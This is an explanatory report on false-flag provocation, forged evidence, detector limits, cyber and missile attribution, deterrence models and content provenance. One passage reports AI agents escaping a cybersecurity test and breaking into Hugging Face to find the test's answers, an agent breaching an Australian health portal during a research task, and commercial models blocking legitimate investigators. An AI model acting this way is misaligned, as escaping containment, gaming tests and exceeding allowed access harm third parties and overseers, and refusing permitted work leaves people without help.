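Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, break this route into steps. They multiply the rate of regional wars by the chance that great powers join on opposing sides, the chance that their involvement creates pressure to escalate, and the chance that efforts to defuse it then fail. They give no numbers, but invented ones show how the steps combine. Suppose great powers join on opposing sides in 20% of regional wars, this creates serious pressure to escalate in 10% of those cases, and diplomacy defuses 90% of those. The chance that a given regional war leads to a great-power war is then 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.2%. If fakes raised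 the first figure to 30% and the second to 15%, and cut the success rate of diplomacy to 80%, the chance would be 0.3 × 0.15 × 0.2, or 0.9%. These three modest changes would make a great-power war four and a half times as likely. The change in diplomacy has the largest effect, because cutting its success rate from 90% to 80% doubles its failure rate.

It is somewhat reassuring that no regional conflict in the Cold War grew into a war between the superpowers. Kempkey and colleagues credit this to careful management that sometimes barely succeeded. Washington and Moscow could talk to each other, usually had hours to decide, could distance themselves from their allies' actions, and recognised each other's nuclear limits. AI could erode several of these advantages at once. Faster weapons leave less time, and synthetic media make it harder for governments in a crisis to agree on what has happened.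 Better verification tools and AI-assisted crisis management could counteract these effects.

India and Pakistan are the best example. Both have nuclear weapons, they have a history of crises that began with attacks by militants, and, as Kempkey and colleagues point out, great powers are backing opposing sides for the first time. Kempkey and colleagues also mention Sudan, where six outside states are involved and Russian and American naval forces operate close to each other. In 2024 the world had 61 active conflicts involving states, the most in any year since records began in 1946, which gives a provocateur many possible targets.

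They judge whether AI is likely to make each step more or less probable, without claiming to know by how much. Their conclusions all depend on capable AI spreading to smaller states and armed groups. That condition has largely been met for forged evidence, since almost anyone can now make a convincing fake. The later steps still depend on what large governments choose to do.

The provocateur does not control those choices either. Kestria might forge its recording only to tie down two armies, then find that Orland and Vesk had each called on an ally with nuclear weapons. Kestria could then confess to the forgery, but the allies might not believe the confession, and they would already be reacting to each other's forces.

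## How do investigators establish that evidence is fake and who made it?

Fake evidence can describe a real event, so investigators have to answer four questions separately: whether the item is genuine, whether the event happened, who made the item and who commissioned it. Suppose Vesk's analysts prove that software produced the voice on Kestria's recording. Orland's army might still be about to cross the river. A spy who had heard of a real order but had no proof might fake a recording to convince others. And if the analysts traced the file to a freelance hacker, they still wouldn't know who had paid for it.

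In March 2026, news outlets published a photograph of an American pilot kneeling in front of a Kuwaiti man after parachuting from his jet. The pilot in the image had only four fingers on each hand, and fact-checkers found Google's SynthID watermark in the file. But the event had happened, and Al-Monitor (2026) cites the picture as an example of authentic images that people had "enhanced" with AI.

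A genuine photograph can also be used as false evidence. During the same war, an X user posted a photograph of armed men as proof that Hezbollah and the Lebanese army had captured towns in northern Israel. PolitiFact (2026) found that the photograph was genuine but showed a Hezbollah exercise, and that Reuters had published it in May 2023.

Real images and videos with false captions are much more common than AI fakes. In *The Synthetic Media Shift*, Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos (2026) sorted about 150,000 posts that contributors to X's Community Notes had marked as misleading. About 60% of the images and 76% of the videos were genuine but miscaptioned. Only 16% of the images and 13% of the videos were AI-generated, so even a perfect AI detector would not have flagged most of this material.

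### Examining the file

Digital files often keep traces of how they were made. A camera writes the date and its own model into the metadata, and some AI tools add a watermark. If a forger pastes part of one JPEG image into another, the pasted area may have a different compression history from its surroundings. Error level analysis maps such differences. All these traces are fragile. A forger can rewrite metadata, and many messaging apps remove it and compress the picture again.

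Misusing these methods can also make a real picture look fake. *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War* (anlen and Alimardani, 2026) describes an X account, supposedly run by a research institute, that used error level analysis to declare a *New York Times* photograph of a Tehran crowd fabricated. The thread drew more than 600,000 views. But the account had analysed a screenshot of an Instagram post, and screenshots add compression traces unrelated to the original image. Another user posted coloured "heatmaps" as proof that AI had made photographs of a strike on a Tehran square. Two specialists said these looked nothing like real forensic output, and one thought the heatmaps were themselves AI-generated.

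The best evidence that the photographs of the square were authentic came from a second photographer rather than from the files themselves. He had captured the same scene seconds later from a different position. Faking two consistent views is harder than faking one, although a determined sceptic could still object that both men worked for the same wire service.

Analysts can also compare a picture with the real things it supposedly shows. PolitiFact checked a video that appeared to show the aircraft carrier USS *Abraham Lincoln* sinking and found that the lines on the vessel did not match real pictures of the ship. Analysts also look for earlier copies to check when and where a picture was taken. A reverse image search on a still from a video of an explosion, supposedly in Iran, led to a 2015 warehouse fire in Tianjin, China.

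Searches like this work well on recycled material because there is an original to find. A newly generated recording has none, so Vesk's analysts would have to look for faults in the sound. They could compare its echo with the echo in real recordings from the commander's office. If the microphone picked up the hum of the mains supply, they might be able to date the recording, because the frequency of the hum varies slightly and power companies log the changes. But Kestria can avoid these tests by making the file sound like a bad phone line.

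### Detectors and the base-rate problem

Because people are poor judges of AI fakes, many now rely on detection software. Most detectors are AI models trained on real and fake examples to score how likely an item is to be fake. They tend to do well on fakes that resemble their training examples and badly on others. *VendorBench-100* (2026), a benchmark of image detectors, describes the results of earlier tests on real-world material as "consistently discouraging".

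Chrysidis and colleagues tested three specialised detectors and three general AI models on about 21,700 images from X, half of them AI-made. The systems caught between 41% and 70% of the AI images and wrongly flagged between 15% and 31% of the genuine ones. They also got worse as image generators improved. One detector, RINE, caught 75% of the AI images from early 2023 but only 39% of those from late 2025. Some of the apparent errors may be due to wrong labels, since the researchers agreed with only 91% of the "AI-generated" labels when they checked a sample by hand.

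Results depend heavily on which detection tool is used. In *REALIS* (2026), another image benchmark, detectors wrongly flagged 16% of real images on average, but some flagged fewer than 1% and one flagged more than half. *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users* (Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2026) tested five popular tools on 15 authentic photographs from the Iran war. One tool labelled six of them AI-generated. Two made no such mistakes but were the worst at catching photographs that the researchers had altered heavily with AI, and one of these two missed ten out of 15. Across the whole test, which also included lightly retouched pictures, the tools disagreed about 35 of 45 images.

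Ordinary processing, such as blurring or compression, causes many detector errors. When Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, posted a video of himself in a café to show that he was alive, people shared a result from the detector Hive that gave a 96.9% probability that the video was AI-generated. Blachez and colleagues think a background-blur filter misled the detector. Pirogov and Artemev (2025) found in *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild* that simple JPEG compression can badly weaken detectors. Fewer than half of the detectors they tested scored above 60% on a scale where guessing scores 50%.

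Some of the detectors' bad results reflect poor set-up. Three open-source detectors originally scored between 61% and 69% on deepfakes that had circulated in 2024, against 82% for the best commercial product. *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection* (Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung, 2025) raised one open-source method to 81% by choosing better settings. The New York Times' *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* found that detectors did better with fake audio than with fake pictures and video, which would help Vesk. But products have narrow purposes. One commercial tool that *Fit for Purpose?* (2025) tested on political deepfakes was built mainly to check faces for identity verification, and would be no use on a voice recording or a satellite image.

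Even a good detector can flag more genuine items than fakes when fakes are rare. Suppose an intelligence service screens 10,000 items, of which 100 are fake, with a detector that catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of genuine items. It would flag 95 fakes and 495 genuine items, so the chance that a flagged item is fake is 95/590, or about 16%. An overall accuracy figure doesn't reveal this problem, because software that labeled every item genuine would be 99% accurate here without catching any fakes.

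The table repeats the calculation with the error rates that Chrysidis and colleagues measured for four of their six systems.

| Detector | Fakes caught | Genuine items flagged | Chance a flagged item is fake, if 1 in 100 items is | Chance a flagged item is fake, if half are |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical | 95% | 5% | 16% | 95% |
| GPT-5-mini | 55% | 15% | 4% | 79% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 52% | 21% | 2% | 71% |
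| Gemma 3 27B | 70% | 31% | 2% | 69% |
| SPAI | 41% | 25% | 2% | 63% |

Detectors are therefore more useful for checking an item that is already suspicious than for screening everything that arrives. In the earlier example, Kestria's recording raised the Vesk general staff's estimated probability of an attack to 80%, leaving a 20% chance that the recording was fake. Suppose the staff has an audio detector with GPT-5-mini's error rates. If it flags the recording, the estimate falls to about 52%. If it doesn't, the estimate rises to about 88%. Neither result is conclusive, and the second may be worthless because Kestria could have revised the recording until it passed the same detector.

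### Planted clues in computer attacks

Hackers leave other clues, such as the code they use, the servers it contacts and the hours they work. An intruder can fake any of these to frame someone else.

On 9 February 2018, the day the Winter Olympics opened in Pyeongchang, South Korea, malware now known as Olympic Destroyer attacked the organisers' computers. Parts of it resembled the tools of Lazarus, a North Korean hacking group. The most striking match was in the "Rich header", a hidden list, added by Microsoft's software, of the tools used to build a program. On 13 February analysts at the Russian security company Kaspersky noticed that the malware's file-wiping component had the same header as a Lazarus program.

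Kaspersky's *The devil's in the Rich header* explains how the company's analysts showed that the program's header was forged. The header indicated that the program was built with Visual Studio 6, a toolkit from the 1990s. But the program contained start-up code that only the 2010 version produces, and it referred to a Windows component that did not exist in the days of Visual Studio 6. Somebody had copied the header from the North Korean malware. The analysts also found another version of the program in which the attackers seem to have forgotten to fake the header. It was apparently compiled in a hurry, less than two hours after the attack on Pyeongchang's hotels.

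This removed one piece of evidence against North Korea but didn't show who had planted it. SecurityWeek reported that analysts had also found possible links to Russian and Chinese hackers. Recorded Future, a company that tracks such groups, noted that analysts can measure shared code as a percentage of bytes, but an expert must still judge what the overlap means. American intelligence officials had other sources, and by late February they were telling reporters that Russian military spies were responsible and had tried to make the attack look North Korean, according to ITPro's *Kaspersky* (2018). In October 2020, 32 months after the Games, American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over this and other attacks.

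The attack resembles an outsider's attempt to turn two rivals against each other. North and South Korean athletes marched together at the opening ceremony, and a belief that the North had sabotaged it could have damaged the brief thaw between the two countries. But Russia had its own grievance against the Olympic authorities, who had banned its team for doping, and its hackers may simply have wanted someone else to take the blame.

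An attacker can also use another group's tools instead of forging clues. In October 2019, British and American security agencies revealed that Turla, a Russian hacking group, had been using Iranian hackers' tools and servers, almost certainly without the Iranians' knowledge. An investigator who correctly traced the software to its Iranian makers could still have blamed the wrong group for Turla's attacks. Turla may have cared more about reaching the Iranians' victims than about framing Iran.

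In February 1998 American officials wrongly suspected Iraq of breaking into unclassified Defense Department systems, although nobody had planted clues to mislead them. Intruders had broken into at least eleven systems by late that month, as 2,000 Marines were on their way to the Persian Gulf in a dispute with Iraq over weapons inspections. Investigators followed part of the trail to Emirnet, an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates that was one of the few gateways into Iraq. This raised alarm at the highest levels of the Pentagon, according to the National Security Archive (2023), a research institute that publishes declassified documents. The deputy defence secretary called the intrusions the most organised and systematic attack the Pentagon had yet seen.

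The investigation, code-named Solar Sunrise, took more than three weeks. Agents collected computer logs from Harvard and elsewhere and obtained a court order to intercept data. On 25 February they searched two homes in California, where two teenagers confessed. An older teenager in Israel, who called himself "The Analyzer", had been guiding them.

Suspecting Iraq was reasonable, but the evidence was weaker than it looked. The timing and targets seemed to fit Iraq because everyone was already thinking about Iraq. The route through Emirnet showed only that the intruders had passed through a machine there. Someone trying to frame Iraq would have chosen the same month and route.

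### A missile in a Polish village

Wreckage is harder to forge than code, but investigators can still be unsure who fired the weapon. On 15 November 2022, during one of Russia's largest attacks on Ukraine, a missile killed two men at a grain facility in Przewodów, a Polish village near the Ukrainian border. Poland belongs to NATO, so a deliberate Russian strike could have drawn the alliance into the war.

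| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 15 November 2022, about 15:40 | The missile hits Przewodów |
| That evening | President Zelensky says Russian missiles hit Poland; Poland puts some units on higher alert and summons Russia's ambassador; its president, Andrzej Duda, says there is no evidence of who fired |
| 16 November, early afternoon | NATO's secretary general says a Ukrainian air defence missile probably caused the blast |
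| 28 September 2023 | Poland's justice minister confirms that the missile was Ukrainian |
| 2024 | Prosecutors suspend the investigation |

Poland's foreign ministry first described the missile that fell in Przewodów as "Russian-produced". That fairly described the origin of the design, but it was easy to misread as a statement about who had fired it. The fragments came from an S-300, a Soviet-designed system that both the Russian and Ukrainian armies used. The missile's range was better evidence of who had fired it. Ukrainska Pravda's *Polish investigators say Ukrainian air defence missile fell in Przewodów* (2023) reports that the missile could fly at most 90 km, while Belarus, where Russia had forces, was 150 km away in a straight line. The experts ruled out a launch from Russian territory for the same reason.

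NATO's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, gave a preliminary judgement before proof of this kind was available. After allied ambassadors had met, he said there was no sign of a deliberate attack or of Russian preparations for one. His press conference was scheduled for about 12:30, roughly 21 hours after the explosion (NATO, 2022). This preliminary judgement was enough for a government deciding whether it was under attack. The Kyiv Independent (2023) reported that prosecutors needed ten more months to establish "categorically" that Ukraine had launched the missile.

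Ukraine never fully accepted the result. An official quoted in Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine does not consider investigation into Przewodów missile crash complete* (2023) said that the Polish conclusions could not be final until Ukraine's own commission had reported. Poland had not let Ukraine join its inquiry, and when Polish prosecutors suspended the case, they blamed Ukraine's refusal to cooperate, according to Amru's *The investigation into the fall of the rocket in Pshevodovo was suspended*.

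In September 2025 an interviewer asked Duda, by then out of office, whether Zelensky had pressed him to say that the missile was Russian. "You could say that," he replied, and added that he had seen it as an attempt to bring Poland into the war. This is one man's account, given three years later, and Zelensky may have believed what he was saying. Still, a real accident and a neighbour's confident accusation were enough to create the danger without any forged evidence.

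The Przewodów investigation depended heavily on finding the wreckage quickly, as the case of another missile shows. In April 2023 Poland announced that it had found a Russian Kh-55 missile in a forest near Bydgoszcz, where it had probably lain since December 2022. More than two years after the missile came down, prosecutors still could not determine exactly when it fell or what path it had flown. They had even asked botanists to examine the lichens growing on the debris, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Poland still investigating fall of Russian missile near Bydgoszcz in December 2022* (2025).

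### What AI changes for investigators

AI makes clues based on style less reliable. Language models that can imitate a person's writing could presumably also copy a hacking group's habits, such as how it names files and the language of its error messages, though this is expected rather than observed. The people who framed Lazarus exposed the forgery by pasting an old label onto a new program. An AI coding agent could have rebuilt the whole program with the old tools so that the label matched.

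AI can also speed up investigations. In July 2026 the AI company Hugging Face discovered that an AI agent had broken into its systems. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events and separate real damage from decoys. This took hours instead of the usual days. The commercial models they tried first blocked their requests because the models' safeguards could not distinguish investigators from attackers, so the staff used a downloadable Chinese model on their own computers.

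Hugging Face learned from this what the intruder had done, but on 16 July it did not know which model the agent ran on or who was behind it. OpenAI provided the answer five days later. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its own models had escaped from a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face while looking for the test's answers. No human had directed them to. OpenAI made the connection only on 20 July, after an alert about suspicious activity on its own systems. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs.

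An intrusion by an AI agent may therefore have no hostile sponsor. A government that finds such an agent in its military network during a crisis will naturally ask which enemy sent it, even though there may be none. The agent's owner may also be unaware of the intrusion. On 19 June 2026, another OpenAI agent, which someone had asked to research medical spending, broke into a data portal of Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a retrospective review, and emailed the responsible agency on 10 September. The agency did not notice the email until the next day, and the news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

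Accidents like these also give guilty states a new excuse. A government whose hackers are caught could claim that an AI agent acted on its own, and after 2026 that claim would not sound absurd.

### Can investigators finish in time?

A suspected missile attack may leave leaders less than half an hour to respond. Vesk has about six hours between midnight and dawn. Most of the investigations described here took much longer.

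| Investigation | Time taken | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated detector | Usually seconds or minutes | A score that is often wrong |
| AI analysis of Hugging Face's logs | Hours | What the intruder did |
| First proposed Community Note on an AI image | About 12 hours (median) | A user's challenge to the post |
| NATO's assessment of Przewodów | About 21 hours | Probable owner of the missile |
| OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face | 10 days after the break-in began | Whose agents were responsible |
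| Solar Sunrise | More than three weeks | Names of the intruders |
| Polish prosecutors' finding on Przewodów | About ten months | Confirmed owner of the missile |
| Charges over the Olympic attack | 32 months | Named suspects and their employer |

Identifying the people behind a forgery usually takes longest, but Vesk can leave the search for Kestria until the danger has passed. To decide whether to attack, it first needs to know whether Orland's troops are about to cross the river, and a patrol may be able to find that out before any laboratory finishes analyzing the recording.

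If shells had really fallen on a Vesk outpost, this shortcut would not be available. Vesk would have to find out who had fired them before it could safely hit back. At Przewodów, even a provisional answer to that question took most of a day.

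## Does better attribution deter false flags?

Identifying the culprit can also prevent the next attack, because a state that expects its victim to identify it has less to gain from attacking. Some improvements in forensics therefore reduce false flags. But *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) proves that other improvements make attacks more frequent, because a defender who learns more can become less willing to retaliate. The paper models attackers who want to escape blame. Some of its lessons reverse for a provocateur, who wants someone else to be punished.

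### How one attacker gives cover to the rest

The model has several possible attackers and one defender. At most one attacker at a time gets an opportunity to attack and decides whether to take it. The defender then sees a noisy signal, which stands for everything it knows about the incident, such as the servers involved or the style of the code. The signal can be a false alarm, point to the wrong party, or fail to reveal a real attack.

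Next the defender decides whether to retaliate. It gains y by retaliating but loses 1 if its target is innocent. If it thinks a suspect is guilty with probability b, retaliation is worth y − (1 − b) on average, so it retaliates when b is greater than 1 − y. A defender whose y is 1/4 must be more than 75% sure. A defender with more to gain, perhaps because its public is furious, will retaliate when it is less sure.

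Each attacker weighs its gain from attacking against the added risk of retaliation, which depends on what the other attackers do. If North Korea starts attacking more often, it becomes a more likely culprit in every unexplained incident. Russia and Iran become less likely culprits, so they face less retaliation and attack more. The attackers' actions are strategic complements, as in the spiral of fear, but the cause here is impunity. Wolitzky told MIT News that if his first instinct after every cyberattack were to retaliate against Russia and China, "this gives North Korea and Iran impunity".

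### When better detection backfires

In one of the paper's examples, Iran is the defender, and Israel and Saudi Arabia are the possible attackers. In each period, either Israel, Saudi Arabia or nobody can attack, with a one-in-three chance of each. Iran's y is 1/4, and Iran has no false alarms. The table gives the chance that Iran sees each signal after an attack.

| Attacker | Iran notices nothing | Attack looks Israeli | Attack looks Saudi |
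|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, at first | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| Israel, after Iran improves its detection | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Saudi Arabia, throughout | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

At first, Israel uses 4/5 of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia uses half. The chance that an attack that looks Israeli really is Israeli is therefore

(4/5 × 2/3) / (4/5 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 1/3) = 16/21,

or about 76%, just enough for Iran to retaliate. An attack that looks Saudi is certainly Saudi, so Iran retaliates for that too. The threat deters both attackers when they have little to gain.

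Iran then improves its sensors and detects every Israeli attack, but the ones it used to miss now look Saudi. An attack that looks Saudi is now Saudi only 38% of the time, so Iran stops retaliating for those. Saudi Arabia no longer fears retaliation and attacks at every opportunity. An attack that looks Israeli is now more likely to be Saudi than before, and Iran's confidence that Israel is responsible drops to 62%. Iran stops retaliating for those attacks as well, and Israel also begins to attack at every opportunity.

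Iran now misses one attack in six instead of one in three, but the chance of an attack in any period has risen from 43% to 67%. The example starts with Iran barely above its threshold, so it proves only that such a collapse is possible.

In a second example, North Korea is the only suspect. The United States gets an alarm pointing to North Korean servers after 3/4 of real attacks, but also in 1/4 of periods without an attack. It retaliates if it is more than 50% sure that North Korea attacked. North Korea's gain from attacking is 1/3 the size of its loss from retaliation. The two sides settle into a pattern in which North Korea attacks 1/4 of the time, so the probability that an alarm reflects a real attack is exactly 50%.

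American analysts then discover a snippet of code that only North Korea uses, and they can find it in a quarter of its attacks. At the old attack rate, an alarm without the snippet would now be genuine only 40% of the time, so the United States would ignore it. Retaliating only when the snippet turns up would not deter North Korea, because a 1/4 chance of punishment does not outweigh a gain of 1/3. North Korea therefore attacks more often, until its attack rate settles at 1/3 and an alarm without the snippet is again genuine 50% of the time.

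Both results depend on the attackers knowing what the defender can detect. Other improvements always strengthen deterrence, such as raising fewer false alarms or detecting additional attacks that the defender can correctly attribute. The defender may also do better if it doesn't detect attacks that it cannot attribute to anyone, because detecting them makes it doubt the rest of its evidence.

### Whom would an impostor copy?

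Baliga and colleagues then let one attacker, the mimic, disguise its attacks as somebody else's. Other things being equal, the mimic is more likely to copy a party that is more aggressive or easier to detect, identify or imitate.

Being easy to detect and identify can attract impostors, though the reason is less obvious. If the defender notices nearly all of North Korea's attacks and nearly all of them look North Korean, an attack that looks North Korean is strong evidence against North Korea, and the defender has little reason to suspect a mimic. Imitating a group whose attacks often resemble someone else's gives an impostor less cover.

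AI is probably making imitation easier. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) had AI agents imitate five hacking groups linked to Russia, China and North Korea on simulated networks. In the runs where the agents took over the network, 55% to 80% of their techniques matched the published profile of the group they were copying. Matching a public profile is easier than fooling an analyst who also has secret sources. Some of the researchers also work for a company that develops AI security tools. AI helps investigators too, and *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) leaves open which effect will be stronger.

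The mimic in this model wants only to escape punishment, so it does equally well whether the defender hits an innocent party or does nothing. A provocateur, by contrast, fails if the defender does nothing.

Suppose the second attacker in the Iranian example is a provocateur who wants Iran to strike Israel. At first, a third of its attacks look Israeli, and Iran retaliates against Israel for each of those. The provocateur can use only about 53% of its opportunities, because beyond that Iran would no longer be sure enough of Israel's guilt to retaliate. After Iran's sensors improve and its confidence collapses, Iran never retaliates, so the provocation fails. Iran's hesitation encourages ordinary attackers, but it also protects Iran from being tricked into a war.

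A provocateur also needs the innocent party to fight back. Edwards, Furnas and colleagues studied when a third party or an accident can break a peace between two others in *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame* (2017). In their "blame game", the peace breaks only if the victim finds it worthwhile to blame its rival and the rival, once blamed, finds it worthwhile to attack. Many real attacks would not meet the first condition. Syria, for example, kept quiet at first when Israel destroyed an unfinished nuclear facility on Syrian territory, because accusing Israel without being able to punish it would have made Syria look weak.

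A victim that is unsure whether it can hurt the rival will blame it if the chance that it can is greater than

(C − n) / (g + C),

where g is the gain from blaming a rival it can hurt, C is the cost of blaming one it can't, and n is the cost of staying silent. With invented values of 6 for g, 10 for C and 2 for n, the victim must be more than 50% sure. If public anger raises n to 6, 25% is enough. Despite the risk of a denial from Orland, Kestria might therefore do better to publish evidence of an attack than to pass it on secretly, since publicity makes silence more expensive.

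### What a perfect forgery leaves unchanged

Suppose shells hit a Vesk outpost, and Vesk would find exactly the same evidence whether Orland or Kestria's disguised commandos had fired them. The attack is certainly real, and nobody else could have done it. In the model, Vesk's belief in Orland's guilt depends only on how likely Orland and Kestria each were to attack in the first place. If Orland was nine times as likely as Kestria, Vesk puts the probability that Orland did it at 9/(9 + 1), or 90%.

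A perfect forgery therefore leaves the prior odds unchanged. The shell fragments are evidence that an attack happened but not of who carried it out, so Vesk's 90% confidence that Orland did it comes entirely from Orland's reputation. Vesk would retaliate if, like Iran in the example, it needed to be more than 75% sure. It would hold back if it learned that Kestria was three times as likely to try this as it had thought, because the odds would fall to 9 to 3, which is exactly 75%. Knowing how often outsiders attempt false flags can matter more than further forensic analysis.

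Better forensics would expose some false flags but make the remaining ones more convincing. Suppose a new test exposes four out of five of Kestria's false flags and never mistakes a genuine Orland attack for one. When an apparent Orland attack passes the test, the probability that Orland was responsible rises from 90% (odds of 9 to 1) to about 98% (45 to 1).

Whether the test protects Vesk depends on how cautious Vesk already was. If Vesk retaliates when it is 75% sure, it used to fall for every false flag and now falls for one in five. If it waits until it is 95% sure, it used to fall for none, because it could never be more than 90% sure, and now it also falls for one in five. But the test also lets the more cautious Vesk credibly threaten Orland, which it couldn't do before.

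### Should a victim hold back when it is unsure?

Baliga and colleagues also asked what a defender should do if it could commit in advance to how it would retaliate, for example through a published doctrine or standing orders. It should generally commit to retaliating more than it would otherwise want to, but not after every kind of evidence.

In another example, a weak clue turns up a third of the time whether or not there has been an attack. A strong clue turns up after half of all attacks and a sixth of the time when there has been no attack. Without a doctrine, the defender retaliates half the time after either clue. The best doctrine is to retaliate three-quarters of the time after the strong clue and never after the weak one. Retaliating after the weak clue deters nobody, because attacking doesn't make that clue more likely to appear.

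*A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence*, a plain-language essay by Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, recommends this combination of firmness and restraint to the United States. It begins with an invented case in which Iranian hackers steal plans for a fighter jet through a Chinese server. Washington blames China and disables Chinese military networks, China attacks Washington's power grid, and an American missile kills two dozen Chinese military coders. The Iranians wanted only to hide, but they came close to starting a catalytic conflict by accident.

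This advice works well against vague evidence, but a provocateur will try to supply evidence that looks clear. Vesk has to ask who else could have produced the same evidence before it treats an attack as clearly attributed. Some American writers have proposed a more rigid rule that would hold governments responsible for any cyberattack launched from their territory, whoever carried it out. Under that rule, Kestria could make Orland responsible just by launching its attack from a computer there.

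Restraint is also risky if the threat is real. Vesk could lose its bridges if it waits for proof, though it could reinforce its own side of the river without attacking anyone.

A milder response would limit the harm done to an innocent rival, but it might weaken deterrence. In the model, giving the defender a more destructive weapon always deters more attacks, but adding a weaker one can reduce deterrence because the defender is tempted to use it when unsure who attacked. The model includes a cost for hitting the wrong party but not that party's reaction, which is the main danger in a provocation.

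In *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, Sukin and Hedgecock (2026) found that retaliation was more likely but milder after deniable attacks. Their participants were cadets at the US Military Academy, however, and officers may prefer milder responses anyway.

An alliance can protect itself against false flags by requiring several members to agree before it retaliates. *Collective deterrence as a classification problem* (Aambø, 2026) modelled a coalition that votes on retaliation and counted striking the wrong adversary as an error. As an illustration, suppose each of four allies votes to retaliate after 80% of real attacks by the suspect and in 20% of cases where the suspect is innocent.

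| Rule | Retaliates when the suspect is guilty | Retaliates when the suspect is innocent |
|---|---|---|
| One member decides | 80% | 20% |
| Three of the four must agree | 82% | 3% |
| All four must agree | 41% | 0.2% |

A majority vote does better than a single decision-maker on both counts, and in Aambø's simulations it was usually the best rule. But these figures depend on each member judging independently, which Aambø calls highly unlikely in practice. If all four allies rely on Vesk's copy of the forged recording, they will probably be wrong together, and the risk of error could be as high as 20% under any of the three rules.

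### What could the law do to a proven forger?

If Orland and Vesk proved that Kestria had forged the recording, they would find few international rules to use against it. In the Lieber Institute's *Deepfake Technology in the Age of Information Warfare*, Hitoshi Nasu, a law professor at the US Military Academy, describes a large unregulated space. The closest rule is in a 1936 convention on broadcasting, which requires its members to prohibit and stop false transmissions likely to harm good international understanding. But a file that a secret agent hands over is hardly a broadcast, and only a limited number of states joined the convention.

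International law also forbids states to intervene in each other's affairs, but only if the interference is coercive. Kestria has tricked Vesk rather than forced it to do anything, and Nasu notes that states routinely spread false information without anyone treating it as coercion. The coercion requirement may be loosening, since British and American officials have described manipulating another country's elections as a prohibited intervention.

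The law of war permits much deception, including deepfakes used as ruses, but it forbids perfidy. Perfidy means exploiting the enemy's trust in the law's protections, for example by faking a surrender in order to kill. A speaker in an interview published by the Carnegie Endowment (2017) thought that false-flag cyber operations outside armed conflict could also count as permissible ruses. One precedent cited in the interview is the British ship *Baralong*, which used the American flag and then fired on a German submarine during the First World War, while the United States was still at peace with Germany.

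Kestria would be in much more legal trouble if its commandos had shelled the outpost. The UN Charter would prohibit the shelling as a use of force against Vesk, whatever uniforms the commandos wore.

The law may be harder on the state that believed the forgery. A state can use force in self-defence only against an actual armed attack, and Nasu argues that a deepfake does not affect whether one took place. He writes about governments that use fakes as pretexts, and a court might be more lenient towards a government that had honestly believed one. Still, if Vesk's army crossed the river because of the recording, Vesk would have invaded a country that had not attacked it.

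Criminal law can apply to individual forgers, but it deters them much less when their own government ordered the work and will protect them. Kestria therefore has more to fear from political punishment, such as sanctions, expelled diplomats or joint retaliation by Orland and Vesk. In the model, if Kestria's gain from the war is a fifth of the harm that punishment would do to it, a chance of exposure above 20% should deter it. A two-year investigation can still add to that chance, even though it is too slow to stop Vesk from attacking at dawn.

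## Can provenance technology show which evidence is real?

Forensic investigators work backwards from a suspicious file, whereas provenance technology lets a camera or other sensor sign a file when creating it. Anyone can then check whether the file has changed. The check takes seconds, which would suit Vesk's general staff at midnight. But it works only on signed files, and a signed photograph can still mislead.

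Certifying genuine records requires only honest people, such as photographers, newspapers and satellite companies, to cooperate. Marking fakes is less reliable because it requires the AI tool's maker to cooperate, and a forger can choose a different tool.

### From a camera to a foreign ministry

The main standard for certifying records is Content Credentials, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of more than 300 organisations and individuals. The technical specification, also titled *Content Credentials*, uses a photograph as its example. Suppose a newspaper photographer in Vesk photographs a burnt customs post with a camera that follows the standard.

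The camera calculates a hash, a short number derived from the data in the picture. Changing a single pixel produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second picture with the same hash. The camera puts the hash into a record called a manifest, along with a thumbnail and statements about the picture, such as which camera model took it.

It then signs the manifest with a private key, a secret number stored in the camera. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but creating a signature requires the private key. The public key comes in a certificate, in which an organisation called a certificate authority vouches for whose key it is. If the camera is online, a time-stamping service can also sign the hash together with the current time. According to a white paper by C2PA (2025), an offline camera's pictures can get a timestamp later, provided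 the certificate has not expired.

At the newspaper, an editor crops and brightens the picture. The old hash no longer matches, so the editing software writes a second manifest with a new hash, a list of the edits and a reference to the original as the "parent". It signs this manifest with its own key and keeps the camera's manifest in the file.

When the picture reaches Vesk's foreign ministry, software there recalculates the hash, checks the signatures and traces each certificate to an authority on C2PA's trust list. It also checks whether the authority has revoked any certificate, for example because someone stole the key. If every check passes, the ministry knows it has the picture the newspaper signed. The part the editor cropped out appears only in the small thumbnail, so a careful official would ask for the original file.

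All this information can be lost when the picture is shared on social media. According to C2PA, platforms that don't support the standard routinely remove or corrupt the manifest, often because they resize the picture. Software may be able to recover a copy from an online store using an invisible watermark or a "fingerprint", a description of the picture that also matches near-duplicates. C2PA recommends that a person review fingerprint matches. Without that review, if a forger added a small tank to a genuine photograph, the altered version might be matched to the original's credentials.

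### What a valid signature proves

Content Credentials establish that the information in them is intact, belongs to the file and comes from a signer whose certificate traces back to the trust list. C2PA stresses that they do not establish whether the information is "true".

| Question about the photograph | What valid credentials can show |
|---|---|
| Has anyone changed the file since the last signature? | No |
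| Who signed it? | The owner of the key, unless somebody stole or misused it |
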